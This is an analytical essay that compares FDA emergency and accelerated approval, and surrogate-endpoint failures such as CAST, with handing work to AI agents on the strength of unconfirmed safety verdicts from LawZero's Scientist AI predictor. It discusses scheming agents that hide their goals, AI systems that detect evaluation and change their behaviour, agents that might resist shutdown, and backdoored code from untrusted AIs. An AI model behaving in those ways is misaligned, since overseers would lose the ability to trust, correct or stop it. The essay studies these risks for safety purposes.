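# Emergency authorization and accelerated approval as precedents for handing work to AI agents too early

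## Early authorization in medicine and early handoff to AI agents

Emergency use authorization and accelerated approval are two legal pathways that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) release a medical product before anyone has proven that it helps patients. Patients get a promising product sooner, but with more doubt about whether it works. AI developers face a related choice when they decide how soon to give AI agents, which are AI systems that act in pursuit of a goal, work that humans no longer fully check. One proposal is to have another AI system, built only to predict, estimate whether an agent is safe enough. Developers who relied on such estimates before independent evidence had confirmed them would also be releasing an unproven product. Writers on AI policy have proposed an "FDA for AI", but no published work appears to fully compare the two early pathways with this situation.

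### Ordinary drug approval

The company that develops a drug and runs its trials, called the sponsor, normally has to show the FDA that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks before selling it. After laboratory and animal studies, the sponsor asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people. Phase 1 trials look for side effects and a tolerable dose in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs of an effect in patients with the disease. Phase 3 trials usually enrol hundreds or thousands of patients and randomly assign them to the drug or to a comparison such as a placebo. The FDA then reviews whether the results meet the legal standard of "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. Ideally, the trials show clinical benefit, which means an improvement in how patients feel, function or survive.

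A drug's clinical benefit can take years to appear. A sponsor can save time by measuring a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, in place of the outcome patients care about. Some surrogates are well established. The FDA accepts lower blood pressure as a basis for ordinary approval, for example, because many trials have linked it to fewer strokes.

### The two early pathways

Emergency use authorization (EUA) is a temporary permission to use an unapproved medical product, or an approved product for an unapproved purpose, during a declared emergency. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must first declare that circumstances justify such authorizations. The FDA can then authorize a product for a serious or life-threatening condition if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and no adequate,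 approved and available alternative exists. "May be effective" is a much weaker standard than the substantial evidence required for approval. The authorization lapses when the declaration ends, and the FDA can revoke it earlier. Until then, it can remain unknown whether the product works, and the statute does not require every sponsor to run a trial that would settle the question.

Accelerated approval dates from 1992, when people with AIDS were pressing for faster access to drugs. Unlike an emergency authorization, it is an actual approval, and its duration is not tied to an emergency. It covers drugs for serious conditions that offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The sponsor must still run adequate and well-controlled trials, but these may show an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is only "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, or on a clinical result that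 appears earlier than survival or irreversible harm. The sponsor must also run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug has clinical benefit. The FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails or if the sponsor does not pursue it diligently.

The two pathways leave different things unproven. Under an EUA, the evidence may be thin even when it concerns the outcome patients care about. Under accelerated approval, the evidence about the surrogate should meet the usual standard, but an effect on the surrogate may not mean that patients benefit. For example, a tumour can shrink without the patient living longer.

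### Scientist AI

A predictor here is an AI system that estimates the probability of statements and is designed to have no goals of its own. A prominent proposal for one is Scientist AI, the main project of LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger of present AI systems to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Language models learn first by imitating text that people wrote for their own purposes, and then from rewards for answers that human raters prefer. They argue that either stage can produce implicit agency.

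*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero plans to raise intelligence while limiting the other two.

LawZero would start by rewriting ordinary training text so that every claim carries its source, a step it calls contextualization. The sentence "Newton has an apple" becomes a record that Newton said so in 1666. That record is true whether or not Newton had an apple, and the system estimates the probability that he had one from all the evidence. Only material such as direct measurements, executed computations and proofs enters the data as fact. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text comes to repeat the claim, whereas attributed text mainly teaches the model about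 the people who make it.

The system has an estimator, which takes a question in its context and returns a probability, and a generator, which produces hypotheses and lines of reasoning for the estimator to score. Fornasiere and colleagues require only the estimator to be neutral, because a misleading argument from the generator does little damage if the estimator scores it without bias. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover.

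The estimator is the predictor proper, and its target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ). The posterior comes from conditioning a prior P₀, which assigns probabilities to statements before any evidence, on the dataset Dₙ of n attributed records. For a statement y in a context x, the trained system returns Q(y | x), an approximation of Pₙ(y | x). Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if the prior, the data and the model class alone determine its outputs, and the effects of its answers have no influence. An honest predictor can still be wrong because the data may be too scarce or the prior poor, and because finite computing power limits how close Q comes to Pₙ.

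Training must also give the predictor no signal about the consequences of its predictions, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. Developers may not reward a version of the predictor because its answers led to good results, or choose between saved versions by measuring errors after deployment. If they later observe what happened, they may add it as ordinary data for a subsequent training run. The reasoning is that a system can reliably reach a difficult goal only if it gets feedback on how close it is, and this kind of training withholds that feedback.

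A forecast can change the event it predicts, as a published election forecast can change how people vote. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore train the estimator on hypothetical questions about how probable the event would be if the output were q. They say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

From these premises Bengio and colleagues derive an upper bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor:

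P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with about the same training loss, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. They expect the product to be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk and nothing in the training rewards such coordination. For example, they imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severe harm to 100 users, over 100 critical turns each, would take 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error occurred in one predictor in a hundred, independently of the other errors, the share of predictors making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. They concede that nobody can compute either factor directly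 in practice, and that experiments can refute a claim that R_shell is small but cannot certify it on their own. The argument does not cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse.

### From guardrail to agent

LawZero intends to use the predictor first as a guardrail that checks another AI system's actions before they take effect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI generates the plausible interpretations of the relevant safety rule, since people word such rules loosely, and estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them. If that probability exceeds a threshold that humans have chosen, the guardrail blocks the action. Developers could also run similar checks while training the agent. The predictor's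 verdict is its estimate that an agent, a design or an action is safe enough.

In a more ambitious use described in the 2025 proposal, human scientists would use Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe and, if so, how. An agent with goals of its own might give them code containing back doors they cannot find, whereas a predictor without goals would have no reason to. Bengio made the same point in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a 2026 interview with the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, when he asked companies not to let an untrusted AI system design the next generation of AI systems.

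Developers could also turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that this might happen if developers fed the system's outputs and new observations into the next query, so that its knowledge built up across calls. They then wanted to avoid this, at least where the system was to stay purely non-agentic, though they thought a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails, was a good starting point for safer agents. In the 80,000 Hours interview of April 2026, Bengio described an agentic version as the next step after the guardrail. Developers would ask the predictor how probable it is that a given action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to build a policy for action. He believes a modified form of training can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee.

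The July 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues does not cover these uses. It excludes the safety of agents built on the predictor and lists safety cases for them as future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes agentic extensions as current research. Yet a verdict would matter most in these uses. A mistaken verdict on a new agent's design affects everything that agent later does, so it may do more damage than a mistaken verdict on one action.

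### State of the work in late 2026

In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The July paper set out requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, and left empirical validation to later work. According to 80,000 Hours, LawZero is training small models from scratch on the new objective and comparing them with ordinary models of the same size. It is also adapting existing open-weight models, which is quicker but gives up the mathematical guarantees.

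In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA was donating computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In September, LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to CAD 300 million from Canada and Germany. BetaKit's headline, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, omits the "up to". The first working products are due in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 magazine piece excerpted from a promotional book, so the date is best read as a goal.

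Handing work to AI agents based on Scientist AI's verdicts is therefore still hypothetical. But companies already use other AI systems to monitor their agents, as Bengio pointed out in the interview, and the problem of unconfirmed verdicts arises with those monitors too.

### Handoff

Handoff means giving AI agents trust or decisions that humans no longer fully check. Humans hand over trust when the agents could seriously harm them and they rely on the agents not to. They hand over decisions when the agents' choices take effect without real scrutiny, even if a person formally signs off on each one.

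People can hand over trust to an AI agent without handing over decisions, and the reverse. A programmer who dictates every feature of a program, but could not spot a security flaw that an agent had hidden in the code, is trusting the agent while still making the decisions. A shop owner who lets an agent pick the window display each week has handed over a decision but risks very little. Some cases are hard to classify, such as an official who makes every decision personally but depends entirely on briefings that an AI system wrote. Both kinds of handoff can range from one person's project to a company's whole research programme, and they differ in how easily humans could take the work back.

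A handoff is premature when it comes before independent evidence has confirmed the judgments it relies on. A premature handoff is not always wrong, since waiting has downsides too. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, thought companies would most likely begin fully automated AI research and feel reassured because an AI system had monitored itself and flagged nothing.

### How the two cases correspond

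The table below pairs the parts of the medical pathways with their nearest counterparts for AI agents. The pairings are inferred from how the two systems work, and LawZero did not propose them.

| Medicine | AI agents | What must hold for the pairing to work |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | AI agent | The agent in use behaves like the agent under test |
| Surrogate endpoint | Verdict | Favourable verdicts go with safe conduct |
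| Clinical benefit | Safe conduct in real use | People can detect harm and trace it to the agent |
| Confirmatory trial | Independent check | The check does not share the predictor's errors |
| Withdrawal | Shutdown | Humans can still stop the agent and undo its work |

Each row of the table is a hypothesis that could fail when checked against the medical record. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI systems detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, whereas a drug's chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial. Safe conduct is also harder to observe than clinical benefit. A trial can count the patients who live longer, but an agent's worst harms may be so rare that months of use without incident provide little evidence about them. The last row may be the weakest, because a company can stop shipping a drug and recall the stock, but a sufficiently capable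 agent might resist shutdown, and any successors it helped design could still be running.

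## Weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of error

Holding a product back until it is proven to work protects people from useless and harmful products. It also keeps the product from people it would have helped, and if their disease kills quickly, some of them die during the wait. The FDA created accelerated approval after people with AIDS made those deaths hard to ignore.

### How AIDS activism led to accelerated approval

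On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 activists gathered outside the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, to demand faster research, development and approval of AIDS drugs. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* describes the protest as the first national action by ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. Yandell's *Picking Up the Pace* reports that the crowd chanted that 42,000 people had died of AIDS. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later reported over 62,000 US deaths by the end of 1988.

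The FDA's *Investigational New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations* (1988) set out faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening illnesses ten days after the protest. The FDA could not have drafted the rule in ten days, so the protest may have added pressure but cannot have started the process. Some advocates thought the FDA was loosening the wrong control. Jeff Levi, who led the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force, wanted it instead to expand a programme that gave patients drugs still under test. In the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*, he warned that once a drug is on the market "there is little control over how it is dispensed".

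ACT UP's members soon decided that access to new drugs would not be enough to save them. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a veteran of the group recalls that they pushed for accelerated approval and also studied trial design with biostatisticians, because they needed rigorous evidence that the drugs worked. They proposed a "parallel track", in which companies would give a new drug free to patients outside its randomized trials while those trials continued. Thousands of people began taking the antiviral drug ddI this way in 1989.

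In April 1992 the FDA proposed the accelerated approval rule. Paul Leber, who directed the agency's neuropharmacology division, complained that the proposal relied on experts' speculation about whether unvalidated surrogates could predict that a drug works. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act* reported his comments beside those of the FDA commissioner, David Kessler, who maintained that the rule did not change the agency's traditional standard. Kessler said the FDA had always been prepared to accept greater risks from a drug when greater benefits were possible. His argument does not answer Leber's objection, because a large possible benefit does not make a surrogate more accurate.

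The FDA published its final rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval*, on 11 December 1992. It paired faster approval with post-approval studies of the drug's clinical benefit, or with restrictions on its use, where the FDA thought these necessary.

### What patients gained, and what they lost

The antiviral drug stavudine (d4T) went through each stage of the new system. About 12,000 patients received it through the parallel track, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval*. It received accelerated approval in June 1994 and full approval in December 1995, so doctors could prescribe it 18 months sooner than if the FDA had waited for the later evidence. Several of the protease inhibitors that helped reduce AIDS deaths from 1996 onwards also reached patients through accelerated approval.

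Imatinib did the same for people with chronic myelogenous leukaemia, a blood cancer. It blocks the abnormal enzyme that drives the disease. The FDA approved it in 2001 after patients' blood counts returned to normal and their leukaemic cells became rarer. A later randomized trial confirmed that it controlled the disease far better than the earlier treatment.

The National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Accelerated Approval Process for New Pharmaceuticals* (2023), the record of a workshop, lists the HIV drugs and imatinib among the pathway's beneficial uses. William Hubbard, a former associate commissioner of the FDA, told the workshop that the programme was a success overall, with about 300 drugs approved between 1992 and 2021, but he worried that confirmatory trials often ran late. Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner, was more doubtful, citing an assessment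 in which only a third of the cancer drugs, and half of the others, had high added therapeutic value.

Activists had doubts almost from the start. *stavudine for everyone*, a 1994 piece from Treatment Action Group, which has roots in ACT UP, described New York activists as haunted by the guidelines they had fought for. The FDA's advisers had concluded that stavudine probably had some benefit, but they could not tell who would benefit or how safe it was. An earlier drug, ddC, had received accelerated approval in June 1992, before the rule was final, and advisers later recommended that the FDA revoke the approval.

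The same group judged ddI even more harshly. By 1992, trials had found that ddI gave a modest benefit but caused some nerve damage and, rarely, fatal inflammation of the pancreas. Some of the 16,000 people who had taken it through the parallel track must therefore have benefited. But in *access versus answers*, Treatment Action Group argued that a much larger trial would have settled the question in six months instead of three years and made the parallel track unnecessary. Although this claim is made in hindsight and can't be tested, it identifies an easily missed drawback of early release, which can make it slower to learn whether a product works. William Schultz, one of the workshop's planners, described the dispute in similar terms. Some patients "do not have time to wait", while others fear that nobody will join a trial for a drug they can already get.

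### Two kinds of error

A regulator can approve a drug that does not work (a Type I error) or reject one that does (a Type II error). For a trial of a given size, a stricter threshold for approval reduces Type I errors and increases Type II errors. Trial designers usually cap the chance of a Type I error at 2.5% and recruit enough patients to keep the chance of a Type II error near 20%, whatever the disease.

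Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that these conventions came from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Rejecting a good batch of goods costs money, but rejecting a good drug for a fatal disease costs lives. They therefore assigned a cost to each error and looked for the trial that would do the least harm on average. The cost here is harm to health, and the expected cost of a trial is:

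E = p₀c₁(Nα + n) + p₁c₂N(β + γn)

N is the number of patients the decision will affect, and n is the number of people in each arm of the trial. The chances of a Type I and a Type II error are α and β. The harm to each patient is c₁ from the side effects of a useless drug and c₂ from going without a useful one. The prior probabilities that the drug is useless or useful, p₀ and p₁, are both set at one half. The last term is the harm from delay. Each extra participant lengthens the trial, which slightly harms every patient waiting for the drug if it works, and γ (0.00004) sets the size of that harm.

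Setting the slope of this expression to zero shows how the best threshold moves. Suppose the trial produces a test score that averages 0 if the drug is useless and μ if it works, and the FDA approves the drug when the score exceeds λ. For a trial of fixed size and even prior odds, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

λ = μ/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/μ

If the two harms are equal, the threshold lies halfway between the two averages. As the disease gets worse relative to the side effects, the threshold falls. Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures for pancreatic cancer (c₂ = 0.71, c₁ = 0.07 and 1,027 people in each arm) give a threshold of about 0.60, close to their own 0.587 and below the conventional 1.96.

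They estimated c₂ from US data on deaths and disability in 2010, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), and used the average harm from medical treatment for c₁. Montazerhodjat and Lo report the following thresholds among their 25 diseases:

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of a Type I error |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
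| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version of the same work, puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. The HIV figure is close to 2.5% because the 2010 data describe patients who already had effective drugs. The same formula would give a far looser threshold for untreated AIDS in 1988, so the activists' demand and today's stricter standard could each have been right in its own time.

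The method makes simplifications that matter here. It uses the same figure for side effects in every disease and assumes that a drug has either one fixed benefit or none. It also treats the decision as final once the trial ends, which leaves out the option of releasing a drug early and continuing to study it. The threshold concerns how sure the FDA should be about the outcome the trial measured. Accelerated approval changes which outcome the trial measures, and no threshold can correct for a surrogate that fails to track benefit.

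The principle has nevertheless spread. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* recommends the same method for device trials because people with a serious, fast-moving condition and no good treatment may accept more uncertainty to get access earlier. People with a milder chronic illness may prefer to wait for a firmer answer.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A product has a 43% chance of working. If it works, it saves 100 lives a month. If it does not, it causes 60 deaths a month. A study that settles the question takes 12 months, and everyone accepts its result. A working product then goes on sale or stays on sale, and a failed one is withdrawn at once.

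The regulator can wait for the study or release the product now and run the study alongside. The two choices differ only during the 12 months of the study, since the regulator does the right thing afterwards in either case. The average gain from early release is therefore:

12 × (0.43 × 100 − 0.57 × 60) = 12 × 8.8 ≈ 106 lives

Early release is the better choice even though the product will probably fail, because its probability of success is above the break-even point of 60/(100 + 60), or 37.5%. The break-even point is below one half because a success would save 100 lives, while a failure would lead to 60 deaths. If a failure would also lead to 100 deaths, the regulator would need a probability of success above one half.

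Now suppose that releasing the product slows down the study, perhaps because patients who can get it from their doctor have no reason to risk being given a placebo. If the study takes T months after early release, but would still have taken 12 months otherwise, the gain becomes:

0.43 × 100 × 12 − 0.57 × 60 × T = 516 − 34.2T

The benefit stays at 516 lives however long the study takes, because a regulator that waited would have released a working product after 12 months anyway. But a failed product keeps doing harm until the study ends. The gain falls to zero at about 15.1 months, so a delay of little more than three months eliminates it. With the two durations that Treatment Action Group gave for ddI, six months for a full trial and 36 months after early release, the invented product would lose about 973 lives on average. These figures don't apply to ddI itself, which did turn out to help.

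The example has so far assumed that withdrawing a failed product ends the harm. Suppose instead that a failed product has a small chance q of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000,000 lives before anyone can withdraw it. With the study back at 12 months, early release is worthwhile only if:

0.57 × q × 1,000,000 < 106

So q must be below about 0.000185, or 1 in 5,400. If the study also stretches to 14 months, the gain falls to 37 lives and q must stay below about 1 in 15,300.

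Nobody could confirm such a small chance by trial and error. To be 95% confident that an event happens less than once in 5,400 tries, an investigator needs about 16,200 independent tries in which it does not happen. Here each try would be the release of a failed product that might kill a million people. The regulator would instead have to rely on an argument that the loss cannot happen, or on a way to make it reversible.

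### The argument for early handoff

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses how developers might hand AI agents virtually all of the work of building successor AIs, making strategic decisions and managing outside dangers. Greenblatt thinks a rushed handoff is likely the best strategy for developers who are in a great hurry and cannot get more time, though he says he will not argue for that claim in the post.

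Part of the case against waiting rests on outside risks. A developer that waits does not stop a rival company, a hostile state or a terrorist group from using powerful AI, and if the rivals are less careful, waiting may let them get ahead. Greenblatt accepts that a handoff could be the better choice even when it is unlikely to go well, if the next developer would do worse.

Few people can do the research needed to make advanced AI safe, while agents about as capable as the best of them could run more than 30 times as fast and in many copies. Much of this research is hard to check because it involves open-ended questions whose answers can't be tested quickly. If people have to understand and verify every result, the whole project moves at their pace, and delegating work that is slow to check saves them little time.

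Greenblatt also thinks that weaker agents are safer to trust. His main fear is "scheming", in which an agent hides its goals and behaves well until it has a chance to pursue them. He expects more capable agents to be more likely to scheme and harder to supervise, so he would hand over to agents only slightly above the minimum ability the work requires and let them decide whether to build and trust stronger ones. He suspects developers will be tempted to train a more powerful model first, because that sounds less frightening than a handoff.

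So "early" has two senses. Greenblatt recommends handing over early in the growth of AI capability, not early in the gathering of evidence, and he would welcome slower progress in capability if it gave people more time to prepare. A developer could stop at the weaker agents, spend two years testing them and still follow his advice. Handing over the same agents after two weeks, based on unconfirmed verdicts, would be a premature handoff.

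In his view, the agents would not need to be perfect at the start. Good enough agents would use their time to improve the next generation's judgment and its alignment, meaning how faithfully it pursues what people want. He calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". Given a good start and about a month's lead over rivals, he puts the chance that the agents would manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%, with a question mark after the figure. He says it is unclear whether the basin exists, how it works, or how easily developers could reach it, though he is fairly confident that something like it exists.

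He writes that a rushed handoff "poses huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be "highly preferable". Most of the post assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming and other reasons an agent might behave well in tests but badly afterwards. He also says he is very uncertain how to estimate the chance that a handoff would go well. A predictor would have to be right about these questions, so the post offers little evidence that its verdict could be trusted. The post is better read as an argument about what to do when time has run out.

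### Testing the argument against the example

Redwood Research does not present the case as a calculation, but the invented example extends to it easily. Let R be the chance that a rival causes a catastrophe during the 12 months of waiting, and that a working product would have prevented it. If that catastrophe also costs 1,000,000 lives, early release is worthwhile when:

106 + 0.43 × R × 1,000,000 > 0.57 × q × 1,000,000

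If the outside risk R is zero, q must stay below 1 in 5,400, as before. If R is 1 in 100, q can be as high as about 1 in 130. At that level, the ordinary gain of 106 lives has almost no influence, and the decision depends on whether R is more than about 1.3 times q. So the argument for early handoff is valid if the outside risk is large enough, and no fixed limit on q can refute it. But nobody has measured R or q, and a small change in either can reverse the answer.

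The 43% is open to the same doubt. In medicine, such a figure can draw on how often similar drugs have succeeded. For an AI agent, it would come largely from the verdict, which still needs confirming. If the true figure were 37%, early release would lose lives in the original example, and an untested forecast could easily be off by six percentage points.

Confirmation may also take longer after a handoff. The ddI programme drew patients away from trials of whether ddI worked, and a handoff could similarly draw people away from checking AI agents, since its purpose is to stop waiting for human checks. If the checks stop altogether, T has no upper limit, and an agent with hidden flaws keeps doing damage until something visibly goes wrong. For flaws that people would notice and that would do no serious harm, Greenblatt suggests that developers could let people and agents work in parallel and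 then decide whether the handoff was worth it. This resembles the parallel track, although he does not make that comparison.

Another difference from a disease is that each AI developer's early release is part of the outside risk that the others face. Pancreatic cancer does not become deadlier when companies race to treat it. If every developer used a high R in the calculation, they would all release early and make the high R come true. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies and countries are caught in such a dilemma, where cutting corners on safety is rational for each of them and bad for all. An agreement to slow down would lower R directly, an option cancer patients do not have.

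The case for a looser threshold in pancreatic cancer is much stronger because the patients who might suffer from a bad drug are the ones who might be saved by a good one, and they can refuse it. A failed handoff could harm millions of people who had no say in it. Company leaders who chose to hand off work would be setting q for everyone else, and Greenblatt imagines some who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligent AI themselves, with a 30% chance that it takes over, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk.

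Waiting still has drawbacks, and the delay may be long. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the Bengio interview, critics of Scientist AI argue that it may arrive too late to matter because AI capabilities are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. A version at the scale of the leading models would need billions of dollars. Bengio answered that LawZero needs more engineers and computing power to speed up over the next year or two, and that with stakes this high the approach is worth trying even with no guarantee of success. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not show that the critics are wrong about timing. If they are right, developers will have to decide whether to hand work to AI agents while relying on weaker monitors than the one LawZero has in mind. If the predictor arrives just in time, they may have only a few weeks to check its verdicts before acting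 on them.

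## Surrogate endpoints and a predictor's verdicts as stand-ins for outcomes

In the invented early-release example, the decision depended on the product's 43% chance of working. For a drug under accelerated approval, that chance depends heavily on whether the surrogate endpoint tracks clinical benefit. For an AI agent, it would depend on whether a predictor's favourable verdict tracks safe conduct. Statisticians have worked on the medical version of this problem since the 1980s, and they found that a measurement can accurately predict which patients will die and still mislead doctors about whether a drug saves lives.

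### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers face a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed them because they believed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. *Surrogate Endpoints And FDA's Accelerated Approval Process* (Fleming 2005) reports that 250,000 to 500,000 Americans a year took them for this purpose. Many people were so sure of the benefit that they thought it unethical to give a control group a placebo.

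The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. The investigators first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. They randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo. All of them had already shown the hoped-for change in the surrogate, which should have favoured the drugs.

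In 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial because too many patients on the drugs were dying. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, reported the final totals. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
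| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The death rate on the drugs was about 2.4 times the rate on placebo, somewhat less than the tripling that Fleming describes. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for milder side effects would have had no warning. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

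### Prentice's criteria

Researchers had been using the word "surrogate" for almost anything that correlated with the outcome they cared about. While CAST was under way, the biostatistician Ross Prentice was working on a stricter definition, which he proposed in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989). Under this definition, a measurement is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

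He then turned the definition into conditions that researchers could check. Suppose the true outcome is death. Let λ(t) be the death rate at time t among patients who are still alive, S(t) the record of the surrogate up to that time, and x the treatment a patient received. The two main conditions are:

Capture: λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

Relevance: λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

The capture condition is met when knowing which treatment a patient had adds nothing to the estimate of the patient's risk once the doctor knows how the surrogate has behaved. The relevance condition is met when the surrogate is related to the risk of death.

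The death rate in each treatment group is an average over the surrogate records in that group. If capture holds, two patients with the same record face the same risk whatever their treatment, so the groups' death rates can differ only if their surrogate records do. A drug that leaves the surrogate unchanged therefore cannot change the death rate. To infer fewer deaths from a better surrogate, researchers also need relevance, and Prentice has to exclude the unlikely case in which several effects on the surrogate cancel exactly.

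Extra heartbeats met the relevance condition in CAST, because people who had them were more likely to die, but they failed the capture condition. The drugs suppressed the extra beats and also raised the risk of death in some other way, so a patient with a calm rhythm on encainide was in more danger than the rhythm suggested.

Under Prentice's definition, a measurement is a surrogate for an outcome only when particular treatments are being compared. A series of blood pressure readings might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Tumour shrinkage can stand in for survival only if the treatments do not differ in their deadly side effects or in their effects on cancer elsewhere in the body.

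His example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the capture condition is to meet. Researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. Their definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough to include nearly every cancer that might kill, but narrow enough that a woman with an advanced cancer faced the same risk of death whether or not she had been in the screening programme. Broadening the definition to include more of the deadly cancers makes it harder to keep that risk equal.

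Molenberghs et al. (2002) point out that the criteria are not straightforward to verify and match Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary. To check capture for a treatment, researchers need outcome data from patients who took it, which the surrogate was supposed to save them from collecting. Even then, if they find no leftover treatment effect, the study may have been too small to detect one.

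### How a surrogate can improve while patients do not

In 1996, Fleming and another biostatistician, David DeMets, described several causal explanations for such failures. Fleming's 2005 article goes through them with examples under the heading "A Correlate Does Not A Surrogate Make".

The disease may change both the surrogate and the outcome without the surrogate causing the outcome. Pregnant women with advanced HIV infection have fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and are more likely to infect their babies. Both result from the amount of virus in the mother's blood. A drug that raised her CD4 count without reducing the virus would improve the surrogate but would not be expected to protect the baby.

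A treatment may also block only one of several routes by which a disease harms patients. In a trial of about 4,000 surgical patients who carried the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in their noses, an antibiotic ointment cut the share still carrying it from 21.3% to 4.6%. *S. aureus* infected the surgical wounds of 2.3% of patients with the ointment and 2.4% without it. The bacteria may have reached the wounds from the skin or the gut.

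Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the surrogate, as encainide and flecainide did. Fleming gives another example from a trial in AIDS patients with a bacterial infection of the blood. Higher doses of the antibiotic clarithromycin reduced the surrogate, the amount of bacteria, by 80% compared with the lowest dose. But the death rate within twelve weeks was 5.7% on the lowest dose, 25.5% on the middle dose and 28.0% on the highest.

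Surrogates can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a drug helps patients in a way that the surrogate does not reflect, researchers may abandon it.

### Validated surrogates and "reasonably likely" ones

To validate a surrogate, researchers usually combine many randomized trials that measured both it and the true outcome. Fleming describes an analysis of 15 trials of chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer. Across 18 comparisons between treatments, those that did more to delay the cancer's return or death over three years also did more to improve survival over five years. This was good evidence for using the earlier measure to judge similar drugs, all based on 5-fluorouracil.

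It was not evidence for every future colon cancer drug. Fleming says that calling a surrogate validated without naming the disease and the class of treatment would be an overstatement. His example is the transmission of HIV from mother to child. When short courses of antiviral drugs prevent transmission, that likely predicts fewer serious illnesses and deaths among infants. Formula feeding also prevents transmission, but where the water is unsafe, it can expose babies to fatal infections.

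Fleming ranks outcome measures in four levels:

| Level | Kind of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True clinical benefit | Longer life |
| 2 | Validated surrogate | Blood pressure as a predictor of stroke, for well-studied drugs |
| 3 | Surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit | HIV at undetectable levels for six months in advanced infection |
| 4 | Correlate only | Blood markers such as PSA in prostate cancer |

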